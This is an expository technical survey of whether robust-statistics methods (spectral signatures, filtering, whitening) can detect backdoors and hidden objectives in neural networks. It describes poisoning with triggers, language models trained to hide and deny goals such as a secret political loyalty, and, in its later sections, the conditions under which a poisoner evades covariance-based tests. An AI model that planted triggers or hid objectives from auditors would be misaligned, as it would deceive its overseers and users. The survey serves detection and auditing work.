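# Whether robust statistics can find deliberately hidden behaviours inside trained networks

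## Backdoors, hidden objectives and the contamination model

Robust statistics is a set of methods for estimating simple quantities, such as an average, accurately even when an adversary controls a small share of the data. Since 2018, researchers have also applied these methods to the internal activations of neural networks, to look for training examples that someone planted to give the network a secret behaviour. Whether the methods can find behaviours deliberately hidden in a trained network is still an open question.

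Robust statistical methods find some poisoned data, under assumptions that can be stated exactly, but they do not certify that a model hides nothing. Both claims need testing. Theorems about contaminated data are easy to mistake for theorems about models, but the two differ more than they appear to.

### Backdoors

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple attack on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. The attacker takes pictures of trucks, sets one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, labels the pictures "deer" and adds them to the real deer images. With 250 of these pictures in the training data, the network classifies 92% of ordinary test images correctly but labels 89% of test images that carry the pixel "deer". With 125, the second figure is 63%.

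A planted behaviour like this, which appears only on inputs that meet a secret condition, is called a backdoor. The pixel that switches it on is the trigger, and the doctored trucks are poisoned examples, meaning training examples that an adversary inserted or altered. Testing the classifier on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal the backdoor, because they lack the pixel. Somebody looking through the deer folder would notice the trucks, so later attackers developed "clean-label" attacks, in which every picture fits its label. These usually need more poisoned examples.

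Language models can have backdoors too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Quito"). In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the models agreed with the user's wrong answer nearly every time the phrase was present, while accuracy without it stayed at about 88%. Finding the phrase by testing would require guessing it. The phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the word pieces a language model reads), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion sequences of that length.

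Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a cruder behaviour during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. Their trigger makes the model output gibberish. As in the truck example, 250 poisoned documents were enough, for every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This share is much smaller than in the truck example, and the guarantees of robust statistics depend on the share.

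### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model learns in training, along with a habit of not revealing it. The model may pursue the goal all the time or only under some condition. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 such behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. Some of the behaviours, like flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary answers. Others, like a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts. The flattering models have no trigger, and their behaviour counts as hidden because they deny it.

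*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors, where a fixed phrase produces a fixed response, to secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances somebody's interests in whatever way the situation allows. The paper's own models fall between the two, encouraging users towards extreme acts that favour a certain politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician. This condition depends on the conversation's meaning, so there is no fixed string to search for. The loyalty was also harder to install than an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, whereas the backdoor reached about 100% after fewer than 1,000 training samples.

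Robust methods need a clean majority, which the training data for a hidden behaviour may not have. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained on example conversations, they used 3,000 that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, so half the fine-tuning data was planted. Lamerton and Roger started with a mix that was about 65% planted, though the loyalty they trained into the model also took hold at just over 3%. A developer who deliberately trains a goal into a model has no need to keep the planted share small.

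### Representations, and the shape of a cloud of points

For each input, a network computes a list of numbers at every layer. The list at a chosen layer is the input's representation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, it has 4,096 entries. To picture this, suppose it has only two. Each image in the deer folder is then a dot on a sheet of paper, and the folder is a cloud of dots.

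The mean is the balance point of the cloud. To get the variance along a direction, we draw a line through the mean in that direction, move each dot to the nearest point on the line, and average the squared distances from the mean. The covariance matrix Σ contains all of these variances, since the variance along a direction v of length one is vᵀΣv. The top eigenvector of Σ is the direction of largest variance, the long axis of the cloud.

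Suppose the real deer form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and the trucks, which make up 5% of all the dots, form a similar cloud centred ten units to the north. The trucks move the overall mean north by only half a unit, but their effect on the variance is much easier to notice. A planted group with share ε at distance δ adds ε(1−ε)δ² to the variance along the line that joins the two centres. The trucks therefore add 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, which raises the north–south variance to 5.75 while the east–west variance stays at 1. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix now points along the north–south line, towards the trucks, and ranking the dots by their distance from the mean in that direction puts the trucks first. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) called this extra variance a spectral signature and used it to remove poisoned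 images from CIFAR-10.

This example assumes that the deer form a round cloud. If their east–west variance is 25, the top eigenvector points east, where trucks and deer are thoroughly mixed, so the trucks go undetected. Hayase and colleagues found that in real data the signature commonly lies in low-variance directions, as it does here. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling it so that the clean part has equal variance in every direction. In the example, this means squeezing the sheet fivefold from east to west, which makes the trucks stand out again. But whitening requires the covariance of the clean deer, and the auditor has only the mixture.

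Tran and colleagues suggest that the trucks form a separate group because the pixel alone is a strong clue to the label, so training rewards the network for amplifying it. Their method failed to pick up the signal in the raw images, where nothing has amplified the pixel. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it. The assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in representation space is called latent separability. It is the obvious target for an adaptive adversary, one who knows the detection method and designs the poison to evade it.

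### What the adversary may do to the data

A contamination model is a formal statement of the adversary's powers. The classical one comes from the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, who supposed that the data follow the distribution

F = (1−ε)D + εW.

In Huber's contamination model, data come from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εW, where D is the clean distribution, W is an arbitrary distribution chosen by the adversary, and ε is the contamination fraction. The adversary adds bad points without seeing the clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a harsher model called strong contamination. In this model, the adversary inspects n clean samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points, where ε is less than one half.

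Poisoning falls between Huber's model and strong contamination. A person who uploads doctored images can add to a dataset and cannot delete other people's pictures, as in Huber's model. But backdoor researchers usually let the attacker see the training data before choosing what to add, which Huber's model does not allow. A guarantee under strong contamination covers this case. The value of ε also depends on what the poisoned examples are counted against. The 250 trucks are 5% when measured against the 5,000 real deer, as Hayase and colleagues count them, and only about 0.5% of the whole training set. An auditor who searches label by label gets the larger figure, but web text for pretraining a language model is not sorted by label.

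A small example shows why ordinary estimates fail here. The readings 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 have a mean and a median (the middle reading) of 10.0. If an adversary replaces the two lowest readings with 1,000 each, the mean jumps to about 230, and larger replacements would raise it without limit. The median moves only to 10.2. Because it depends only on the order of the readings, each replacement can shift it by at most one place, and the adversary must replace five of the nine to move it arbitrarily far. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of the data an adversary must replace to make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. It is about one half for the median, but a single bad reading is enough for the mean. A robust estimator is one whose estimate of a mean or covariance stays accurate despite contamination.

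Corrupted samples can distort directions of high variance as easily as they distort means. Geneticists had found that plotting Europeans by the top two directions of variance in their genetic data produces something like a map of Europe. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, added a small number of corrupted samples, which made the map unrecognisable, and then recovered it with their robust method. This distortion is a nuisance in genetics, but someone looking for poisoned data can use it as a clue.

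John Tukey showed in 1960 how badly standard estimates can behave when data depart slightly from the assumed distribution, and Huber's 1964 paper supplied the first general mathematics. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of a "stability theory of statistical procedures" that came to be called robust statistics by historical accident. For half a century, robust methods for high-dimensional data were either inaccurate or too slow to compute. If the median of each coordinate is taken separately, the error can grow with the square root of the number of coordinates, a factor of 64 for a representation with 4,096 entries. Tukey's multidimensional median avoids this growth but is intractable to compute in general. In 1997 Huber complained that recent proposals still could not handle a table of 2,000 rows and 50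 columns. Then Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with dimension, and Lai, Rao and Vempala independently achieved nearly the same result. The key observation is that if a few bad points move the mean a long way, many of them must lie far out in a single direction, which an eigenvector computation can find. Jerry Li, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote the 2018 work that first applied these tools to a neural network's representations.

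### Two adversaries

Everything so far concerns an adversary who only supplies data, while somebody else chooses the architecture and runs the training. Tran and colleagues assume this, and also that the adversary knows the architecture and the training algorithm. Souly and colleagues likewise consider an attacker who can only change a fixed number of training examples.

A different adversary trains the model, or changes its weights afterwards, and then delivers the finished model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this separately as model poisoning, and its examples include a supplier who tampers with the random numbers used in training.

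A malicious data supplier can affect the model only through someone else's training run, so the evidence is in the training set, and a contamination model describes it. A malicious trainer can withhold the data or hand over an innocent dataset that has little to do with the model. The trainer may not even need poisoned examples, since editing the weights directly can also work. Khilar recounts that, for some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the weights will detect. The hidden objectives in AuditBench were also planted by whoever trained the model.

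### Four tasks

"Detecting backdoors" can mean several tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. The tasks also require different levels of access to the network. An auditor may have white-box access (the ability to read all weights and activations) or may see only outputs.

| Task | What the auditor must hold | What often has to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned examples | The training data and a network trained on it, with readable activations | An upper bound on ε |
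| Judge a model | The model, with white-box access for statistical methods | Clean data or reference models |
| Flag a triggering input at run time | The running model, with readable activations | Clean inputs for comparison |
| Remove the behaviour | The training data and the means to retrain, or else the weights | Clean data, if the auditor repairs the weights |

Robust statistics suits the search for poisoned examples, because a training set is a large sample in which a minority may be bad. The method of Tran and colleagues needs no clean data. It scores the examples under each label, discards the highest scorers, up to one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned examples, and retrains from scratch. It discards examples even under labels with no poisoned ones, because some examples always score highest. With 250 as the assumed number, it discards 375 images for each of ten labels,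 or 3,750 in all, to catch at most 250. A related method splits each label's representations into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies both methods to medical images. It counts the smaller cluster as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of the class, because the clustering step returns two clusters even when the data are clean.

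The contamination model is harder to apply when judging a trained network, because one network is a single data point and the auditor needs something to compare it with. That may be a collection of inputs or a reference model the auditor believes to be clean. Khilar's auditor has the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concentrated on judging finished models because buyers seldom see the training data, and it left the search for poisoned data out of scope. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that statistical analysis of weights works best on smaller models for which reference sets exist, and degrades badly on large ones.

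A run-time filter flags triggering inputs one at a time, after deployment. The auditor does not need to know beforehand that the model has a backdoor, but the filter can detect it only when somebody uses the trigger. Reese and colleagues recommend run-time filtering as one safeguard among several.

Removing the behaviour is a separate problem even when detection works perfectly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found features that identify triggered prompts almost without error. Switching off those in the attention and MLP layers rarely stopped the change of language, but switching off some features in the stream that carries information between layers did suppress it. An auditor who holds the training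 data can instead filter it and retrain the model, provided the filter catches enough of the poisoned data. An auditor with only the weights would usually prune the network or train it further on clean data. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved because the defender cannot be sure that a repaired model is clean.

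## Theory: what robust estimation guarantees, and under what assumptions

The theorems behind these filters address how to estimate the mean of the clean points from a full dataset in which an adversary controls a fraction ε of the points. The median solves this problem in one dimension but not in the 4,096 dimensions of one of the CIFAR-10 representations, and much of the later theory grew out of the reason it fails there.

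### Why medians fail in many dimensions

Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variance 1 in every direction, and an adversary controls 5% of all the points. The adversary sets every coordinate of those points to 1. This value is unremarkable in any single coordinate, where about a third of the clean points lie further from zero. But because the planted points are all on the same side, they raise the median of each coordinate by 0.066. That error is harmless in one coordinate, but over d coordinates it puts the estimated centre 0.066√d from the true one, or about 4.2 when d is 4,096. The ordinary mean does slightly better, with an error of 0.05√d, or 3.2.

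Discarding distant points first would not help, because the planted points are as far from the centre as a typical clean point, √d = 64 units. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error that grows with √d.

The planted points stand out along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, even though they don't in any single coordinate. In that direction the clean points have variance 1, while the planted points are 64 units out and add about 195 to the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues based their 2016 algorithm on the general version of this fact. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie δ/ε out on average in that direction, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. An adversary who controls 5% of the points and wants to move the mean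 by half a standard deviation must therefore add at least 5 units of variance in that direction, whatever the dimension. An eigenvector computation finds the direction, and the error does not depend on the dimension d.

*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses a different method, partly to handle decoy points. An adversary can place a tenth of the bad points far out on both sides of the mean along one line, and cluster the rest off to the side. The decoys cancel out in the mean but dominate the variance, so the top eigenvector points along their line and misses the direction in which the mean has moved. Once the algorithm has removed the most extreme points, the adversary cannot inflate the variance in half of all directions at once. The algorithm therefore splits the space into a low-variance half, where the ordinary mean is already accurate, and a high-variance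 half, where it repeats the process. With 4,096 dimensions, twelve halvings leave a single line, where the median works. The error grows with √(log d), which is about 3 for d = 4,096, compared with 64 for √d.

### What the clean data must look like

All of this needs clean points that behave well, and the usual condition is stability. In units where the clean variance is 1, a set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if two things hold for every direction and every subset that keeps at least a share 1−ε of S:

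- the mean of the subset, along that direction, is within δ of μ;
- the average squared distance from μ, along that direction, is within δ²/ε of 1.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, state the stability condition for a general variance σ², where the two tolerances become σδ and σ²δ²/ε.

The definition covers subsets because the adversary in the strong contamination model can delete good points as well as add bad ones. For a very large Gaussian sample and ε = 5%, the worst deletion for the mean removes the top 5% along some direction, which lowers the mean by 0.109. The worst deletion for the variance removes 2.5% from each end, which lowers the variance by 24%. Both changes are within the limits for δ = 0.11, so the sample is (0.05, 0.11)-stable. A finite Gaussian sample needs on the order of d/ε² points to come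 close to this stability.

A folder of deer pictures might be much less stable. If 3% of the real pictures were taken at night and their representations lie far from the others, deleting them changes both the mean and the variance substantially. The theorems are strong because they require stability only of the clean points and allow the planted ones to be anything. But an auditor who has only the mixture of clean and planted points cannot check stability directly and has to assume it.

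### A certificate for the mean

Stability makes it possible to bound the error of a mean without identifying any corrupted points. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of an (ε, δ)-stable set, and the corrupted set has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, then its mean is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of the true mean.

The proof takes a few lines. Draw the line that joins the mean of the surviving good points to the mean of the bad ones, and call the distance between them the gap. The variance of the whole set along this line is

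(1−ε) × (variance of the good points) + ε × (variance of the bad points) + ε(1−ε) × gap².

Stability keeps the variance of the good points from falling much below 1, and the variance of the bad points cannot be negative. Since the total variance is at most 1 + λ, the gap between the two groups' means is limited. The bad points shift the sample mean by ε times that gap, which gives the bound. For a large Gaussian sample with ε = 5% and no excess variance, the same inequality puts the sample mean within about 0.23 standard deviations of the true mean, in any number of dimensions.

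### The filter

When some direction does have too much variance, the filter removes points until the certificate applies.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v and the variance along it.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise remove points that lie far from the mean along v, and go back to step 1.

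The difficult part is choosing the distance beyond which to remove points. If the clean data are Gaussian, the number of points beyond any distance is predictable, so the algorithm looks for a cutoff with several times as many points beyond it as expected and removes them all. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a cutoff exists whenever there is excess variance, and that at least two thirds of the removed points are bad.

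A randomised version works without knowing the tails. It scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along v, selects the fraction ε of points with the highest scores, and removes each of these with probability proportional to its score. Under stability, the bad points account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes at least as many bad points as good ones on average. With probability at least two thirds, the fraction of good points lost over the whole run stays below a small multiple of ε. On real data, a few rounds are usually enough.

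Repeating the filter also deals with decoys, since removing them exposes the direction they masked. The method of Tran and colleagues lacks this protection because it amounts to a single round of the filter. It also does not test the remaining variance, so it does not produce a certificate.

Each round of filtering goes back over the same points, so they must be kept in memory. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) report in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that storage had limited earlier uses of these methods against data poisoning. Their version reads the data once and needs memory only slightly more than proportional to d. But for data with Gaussian-like tails, it uses on the order of d²/ε² samples, compared with d/ε² for the ordinary filter.

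### Error rates

How accurately we can estimate the mean depends on what we assume about the clean data. If we assume only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, which is 0.22σ at ε = 5% if we ignore constants. If the data have equal variance in every direction and bounded fourth moments, which limit how heavy the tails are, the error is of order σε^(3/4), or 0.11σ at the same ε. For Gaussian data with known covariance, it is of order σε√(log(1/ε)), or 0.09σ.

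No method can beat the √ε rate under that assumption. A distribution with variance σ² can have 5% of its mass 4.5σ from the rest. If a dataset contains such a group, the points may be rare but genuine, or an adversary may have planted them. The data are the same in both cases, but the true mean differs by 0.22σ. Collecting more data does not reduce this part of the error.

More data reduces the sampling error, which is of order σ√(d/n) for n points in d dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, under bounded covariance, the filter's error is roughly the sum of this sampling term and the contamination term, and that the filter does not need σ as an input. With 5,000 images of deer, 250 images of trucks and 4,096 dimensions, the sampling term is 0.88σ, about four times the contamination term.

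That comparison is somewhat pessimistic because the sampling term depends on the effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. This can be far below 4,096 if a few directions account for most of the variance, but whitening raises it back to d.

### When two groups separate

Tran and colleagues use the same algebra to answer a different question, namely when the planted points can be picked out. Let D be the clean distribution and W the planted one, each with variance at most σ² in every direction, and let Δ be the difference between their means. Their lemma is that if

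|Δ| ≥ σ√(6/ε),

then the top eigenvector v of the mixture separates the groups. There is a cutoff such that fewer than a share ε of the clean points lie further than this from the overall mean along v, and fewer than a share ε of the planted points lie nearer.

The covariance of the mixture is

Σ = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Along Δ the variance is therefore at least ε(1−ε)|Δ|². The top eigenvector has at least as much variance as that. The spread within the groups supplies at most σ² of it, and the distance between the centres must supply the rest:

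ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)² ≥ ε(1−ε)|Δ|² − σ².

For ε = 5%, the lemma requires |Δ| = σ√120, or about 11σ. At that distance, the planted group adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ² to the variance along Δ. Dividing the inequality by ε(1−ε) gives (v·Δ)² ≥ 120σ² − 21σ² = 99σ², so the centres are at least 9.9σ apart along v.

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, so at most 5% of either group lies more than 4.5σ from its own centre. The overall mean is 0.5σ from the clean centre and 9.4σ from the planted one. A cutoff 5σ from the overall mean therefore misclassifies at most about 5% of each group.

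Tran and colleagues state the lemma for any ε below one half and call their constants arbitrary, but with the constant 6 this argument works only for ε up to about 5%. At 10%, the constant must be roughly 7.4. It grows further as ε approaches one half, where the overall mean lies midway between the groups and distance from it no longer distinguishes them.

The guarantee also allows up to 5% of the clean points to lie beyond the cutoff. That could be 250 of the 5,000 deer pictures, as many as there are trucks. In the worst case, discarding the 375 highest-scoring pictures would remove all 250 of those deer and only 125 trucks. Chebyshev's inequality allows for very heavy tails, though. If both groups were Gaussian, fewer than one point in 100,000 would fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

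The trucks on the sheet of paper stood out clearly at ten units, slightly less than the 11σ the lemma requires, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, σ² must bound the variance in every direction. For the stretched cloud of deer, σ was 5, so the lemma would have required 55 units. The bound must also hold for the planted group, so the lemma does not cover decoys placed far out on either side.

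For a finite dataset, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with 10 and require on the order of (d log n)/ε samples. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is over a million samples, ignoring constant factors, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per label. So if the method works on representations of that size, the theorem does not explain why. Perhaps the representations have a much lower effective dimension.

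### The cost of knowing the covariance

If the covariance Σ of the clean points were known, whitening would make σ equal to 1 in every direction. Robust covariance estimation reduces the problem of finding Σ to estimating a mean. For centred data, Σ is the mean of the matrices XXᵀ, so a filter can treat each XXᵀ as a point with d² coordinates.

The filter requires a rough estimate of how those new points should vary, which for Gaussian data depends on Σ, the quantity being estimated. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an iterative solution to this circularity. Bad points can greatly increase the sample covariance but cannot decrease it by much, so twice the sample covariance is a safe upper bound on Σ. That bound allows a first robust estimate of Σ, which gives a better bound for the next estimate, and so on.

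The method in the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of d²/ε² samples to learn a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance. With d = 4,096 and ε = 5%, that is 6.7 billion. This many samples controls the errors in all d² entries of the covariance matrix jointly, which is more than whitening needs and takes order d² samples even when the data are clean. To make trucks visible, we only need to know the variance in each direction to within, say, 10%. Order d samples suffice for this on clean data, and also on contaminated data if computing time is unlimited.

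Efficient algorithms seem to need more samples. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) studied algorithms that use only approximate averages of chosen functions over the data. Most known methods fit this description, including eigenvector computations and the filter. For a fixed ε, they proved that any such algorithm with a reasonable running time needs averages so precise that computing them takes nearly d² samples. This is strong evidence of a barrier, though another kind of algorithm could still need fewer samples.

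Efficient algorithms can work with fewer samples when ε, the contaminated share of the data, is small. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, point out that the near-d² result applies only when ε is at least of order 1/log d. For smaller ε, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, found an efficient algorithm that is accurate to within 10% in every direction and needs slightly more than ε²d² + d samples. They also give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better.

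Ignoring constants, ε²d² + d is about 46,000 samples at ε = 5% and d = 4,096, compared with 17 million for d². Once ε falls below 1/√d, which is 1.6% here, the first term is smaller than the second and robustness requires few extra samples. The d² figure for robust whitening applies to a fixed share of bad data. These results are still far from usable software, because the running time is polynomial with an exponent that rises as the sample size approaches the limit.

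An auditor who skips whitening gets a less accurate estimate. With on the order of d samples, Adil and colleagues give an error of order √(εκ) for the mean, measured relative to the clean spread in each direction, where κ is the ratio of the largest clean variance to the smallest. If the deer are spread five times as widely from east to west as from north to south, κ is 25 and the bound rises from 0.22 to 1.1. As a compromise, SPECTRE reduces the number of dimensions before it whitens.

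### How strong a signal must be

Even perfect whitening leaves sampling noise. Suppose the true variance is σ² in every direction and there are no planted points. The sample variance will still be larger in some directions than in others, and the top eigenvector is the direction where it is largest. When d and n are both large, the sample variance along that direction is close to σ²(1 + √(d/n))². With n = 5,250 points in d = 4,096 dimensions, noise alone produces a sample variance of about 3.5σ² along the top eigenvector.

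Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found in 2005 that true excess variance in one direction changes the largest sample eigenvalue only above a threshold. They worked with complex-valued Gaussian data, and later work extended the result to real-valued data. If the excess is below σ²√(d/n), the top eigenvalue is the same as for pure noise, and in the limit the top eigenvector carries no information about the special direction. Above the threshold, the top eigenvalue separates from the rest and its eigenvector begins to align with that direction. The threshold is of the same order as the ordinary sampling error in a covariance matrix. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in the lower-bound paper that estimating every direction's variance to within α takes on the order of d/α² clean samples, so the error with n samples is of order √(d/n).

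For the trucks, the threshold is 0.88σ². A group with a 5% share adds variance equal to 0.0475 times its squared distance from the deer, so it must be at least 4.3σ away to show up. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires 11σ. At that distance the added variance is 5.7σ², well above the noise, and the sample eigenvector would lie about 22 degrees from the true direction. Between 4.3σ and 11σ the eigenvector is informative, but the lemma gives no guarantee. A larger dataset lowers the threshold only if the planted share does not shrink as n grows, and for language models this condition becomes the main difficulty.

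### When most of the data are bad

The guarantees so far require ε below one half. In the fine-tuning data described earlier, 50% or 65% of the examples were planted, and no method can reliably return a single correct mean from such data. If only a fraction α of the points is good, the adversary can make the data form about 1/α clusters that all look equally genuine.

List-decodable estimation gives a weaker guarantee. The algorithm returns a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. The list has on the order of 1/α candidates, where α is the fraction of good points. The filter has to be changed to achieve this, because when a direction has too much variance, the bad points could be at either end. The algorithm may therefore split the data into two overlapping subsets, at least one of which keeps nearly all the good points, and continue with both. Diakonikolas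 and Kane give the best possible error as order σ/√α for data with bounded covariance, and order σ√(log(1/α)) for Gaussians.

Ignoring constant factors, with 35% good data the list would have about three entries, one of them within roughly 1.7σ of the truth. An auditor would still need other evidence to choose among them, such as a few examples known to be clean.

### Estimating the mean and finding the bad points

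A robust estimator can estimate the mean without identifying the bad points, even when identifying them is impossible. Take two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means are 0.13 apart. An adversary who controls 5% of the data can make the two produce exactly the same distribution, by adding points mostly to the right of the one with the lower mean or mostly to the left of the one with the higher mean. Diakonikolas and Kane use a pair like this to prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below order ε, the fraction of bad points. The same example also shows that no amount of data can settle which points are bad, because some of the points planted in one case are clean in the other.

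The 2016 algorithms avoid the problem by targeting only the bad points that shift the mean substantially. Planted points at a typical distance in random directions cancel out, so the filter can keep them. Planted points clustered 1σ from the clean centre shift the mean by 0.05σ and add less than 0.05σ² of variance, so a filter may keep them all and still meet its guarantee.

Whether a backdoor survives filtering depends on how many poisoned examples are left and what a network learns from them. A filter that removed half of the 250 trucks would bring the folder's mean closer to the mean of the real deer, but the remaining 125 would still be enough to plant a backdoor that works more than half the time.

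## Theory: when a poisoner who knows the test can pass it

The bad points that a filter leaves behind have a negligible effect on the mean, but a network trained on data that includes them can learn one rule for ordinary inputs and another for inputs with the trigger. The network may learn the second rule from only a few dozen examples.

### Harmless to the mean, useful to the network

Suppose 1% of the points under a label are poisoned and lie 5σ from the clean centre, in a direction where the clean points have variance σ². The poisoned points move the mean by only 0.05σ. They raise the variance in that direction by 0.01 × 0.99 × 25σ², or about 0.25σ², to about 1.25σ². If the clean points have variance 10σ² in some other direction, the top eigenvector points that way and the poisoned points go unnoticed.

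Yet if both groups are Gaussian, a cutoff at 2.5σ along the first direction puts only about 0.6% of each on the wrong side. A network that computes this one projection can therefore respond to more than 99% of triggering inputs. Even if an auditor knew the direction and used the same cutoff, about 38% of the points beyond it would be clean, because clean points outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1.

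Whitening removes the distracting direction. If it is perfect, the clean variance is 1 in every direction and the variance in the poisoned direction is 1.25. By the earlier threshold for sample eigenvalues, the excess of 0.25 shows up only if it exceeds √(d/n), so the auditor needs more than about 16d samples. For d = 4,096, that is roughly 67,000 examples under a single label, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per label. A real auditor would need even more, because they must also estimate the clean covariance.

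Because training uses labels, it can find a direction that the top eigenvector misses. Suppose 50 trucks carry the trigger and the label "deer", while 5,000 ordinary trucks are labelled "truck". The trigger shifts a truck by 5σ, and the variance is σ² in each of 4,096 directions. Subtracting the average ordinary truck from the average marked truck gives a noisy estimate of the shift, but a well-placed cutoff along it would still sort new trucks with about 11% error, both for those with the trigger and for those without it. Among the images labelled "deer", the same 50 trucks are 1% of the data and far below the threshold, so the top eigenvector carries essentially no information about them.

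The condition for passing the test can be written down. Let m poisoned points, a small share of n, lie δ clean standard deviations from the clean centre. They escape a perfectly whitened test of the top eigenvector when, approximately,

δ² < √(dn)/m.

If the poisoned share m/n is fixed, the right-hand side shrinks as the dataset grows, so an auditor with enough data can detect the poison. If the number m is fixed instead, the right-hand side grows with n, so extra clean data make the poison harder to detect. This result covers only the kind of test the filter depends on, and another statistic might do better.

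### How far apart the groups must be

The other half of the condition is how large δ must be for the backdoor to work. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed triggers that add a fixed shift to an input or its representation. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error on both ordinary and triggered inputs is at most a constant multiple of a clean model's error on ordinary inputs. For Gaussian clean data and a fixed poisoned share, they proved that the length of the shift must grow like √(ln n), so going from n = 5,000 examples to 5 million raises it by only about a third.

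They also proved that the attacker's best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, any shift along it succeeds, however small. A low-variance direction is the hardest case for a covariance test without whitening but the easiest for one with perfect whitening, because even a small shift along it equals many standard deviations of the clean data.

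Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) found in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that effective triggers are not always conspicuous, which makes the auditor's job harder. They studied linear models on Gaussian data with about as many dimensions as samples, holding the trigger at test time fixed and varying its strength in the training data. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose, peaked and then declined, because very strongly marked examples are so easy to fit that they have little effect on the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had concluded that larger triggers work better, but they enlarged the trigger in training and at test time together, so the two results are compatible. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, though their proofs do not extend to deep networks.

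A backdoor can also leave almost no trace in a different quantity, the curvature of the loss as the input changes. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, modelled a wide network as kernel regression, in which each training example influences the prediction at nearby inputs and the influence fades over a length ℓ. He considered a tight cluster of poisoned examples at distance r from a triggering input. With the bell-shaped kernel he analyses, the main part of the curvature at that input is

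(r²/ℓ⁴) × (change in the prediction)².

As r shrinks, the change in the prediction approaches its maximum and this curvature goes to zero. At r = ℓ/10, the change is 99.5% of the maximum, and the curvature is about 1/37 of its value at r = ℓ. The curvature is small because the triggering input is near the peak of the change, where the prediction barely varies with the input. Granziol calls such attacks provably undetectable by spectral methods, but the proof covers curvature at the triggering input, not the covariance of representations. The prediction still varies steeply at a distance of about ℓ from the peak, although an auditor would have to know where to look.

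He links this to neural collapse, the tendency of long training to squeeze the last-layer representations of each class towards a single point. If poisoned and clean deer all ended up at the same point, no statistic of that layer could separate them. But the spread of the clean deer also shrinks, and a whitened test depends on the ratio of the gap between poisoned and clean deer to that spread. Collapse alone does not determine whether this ratio rises or falls.

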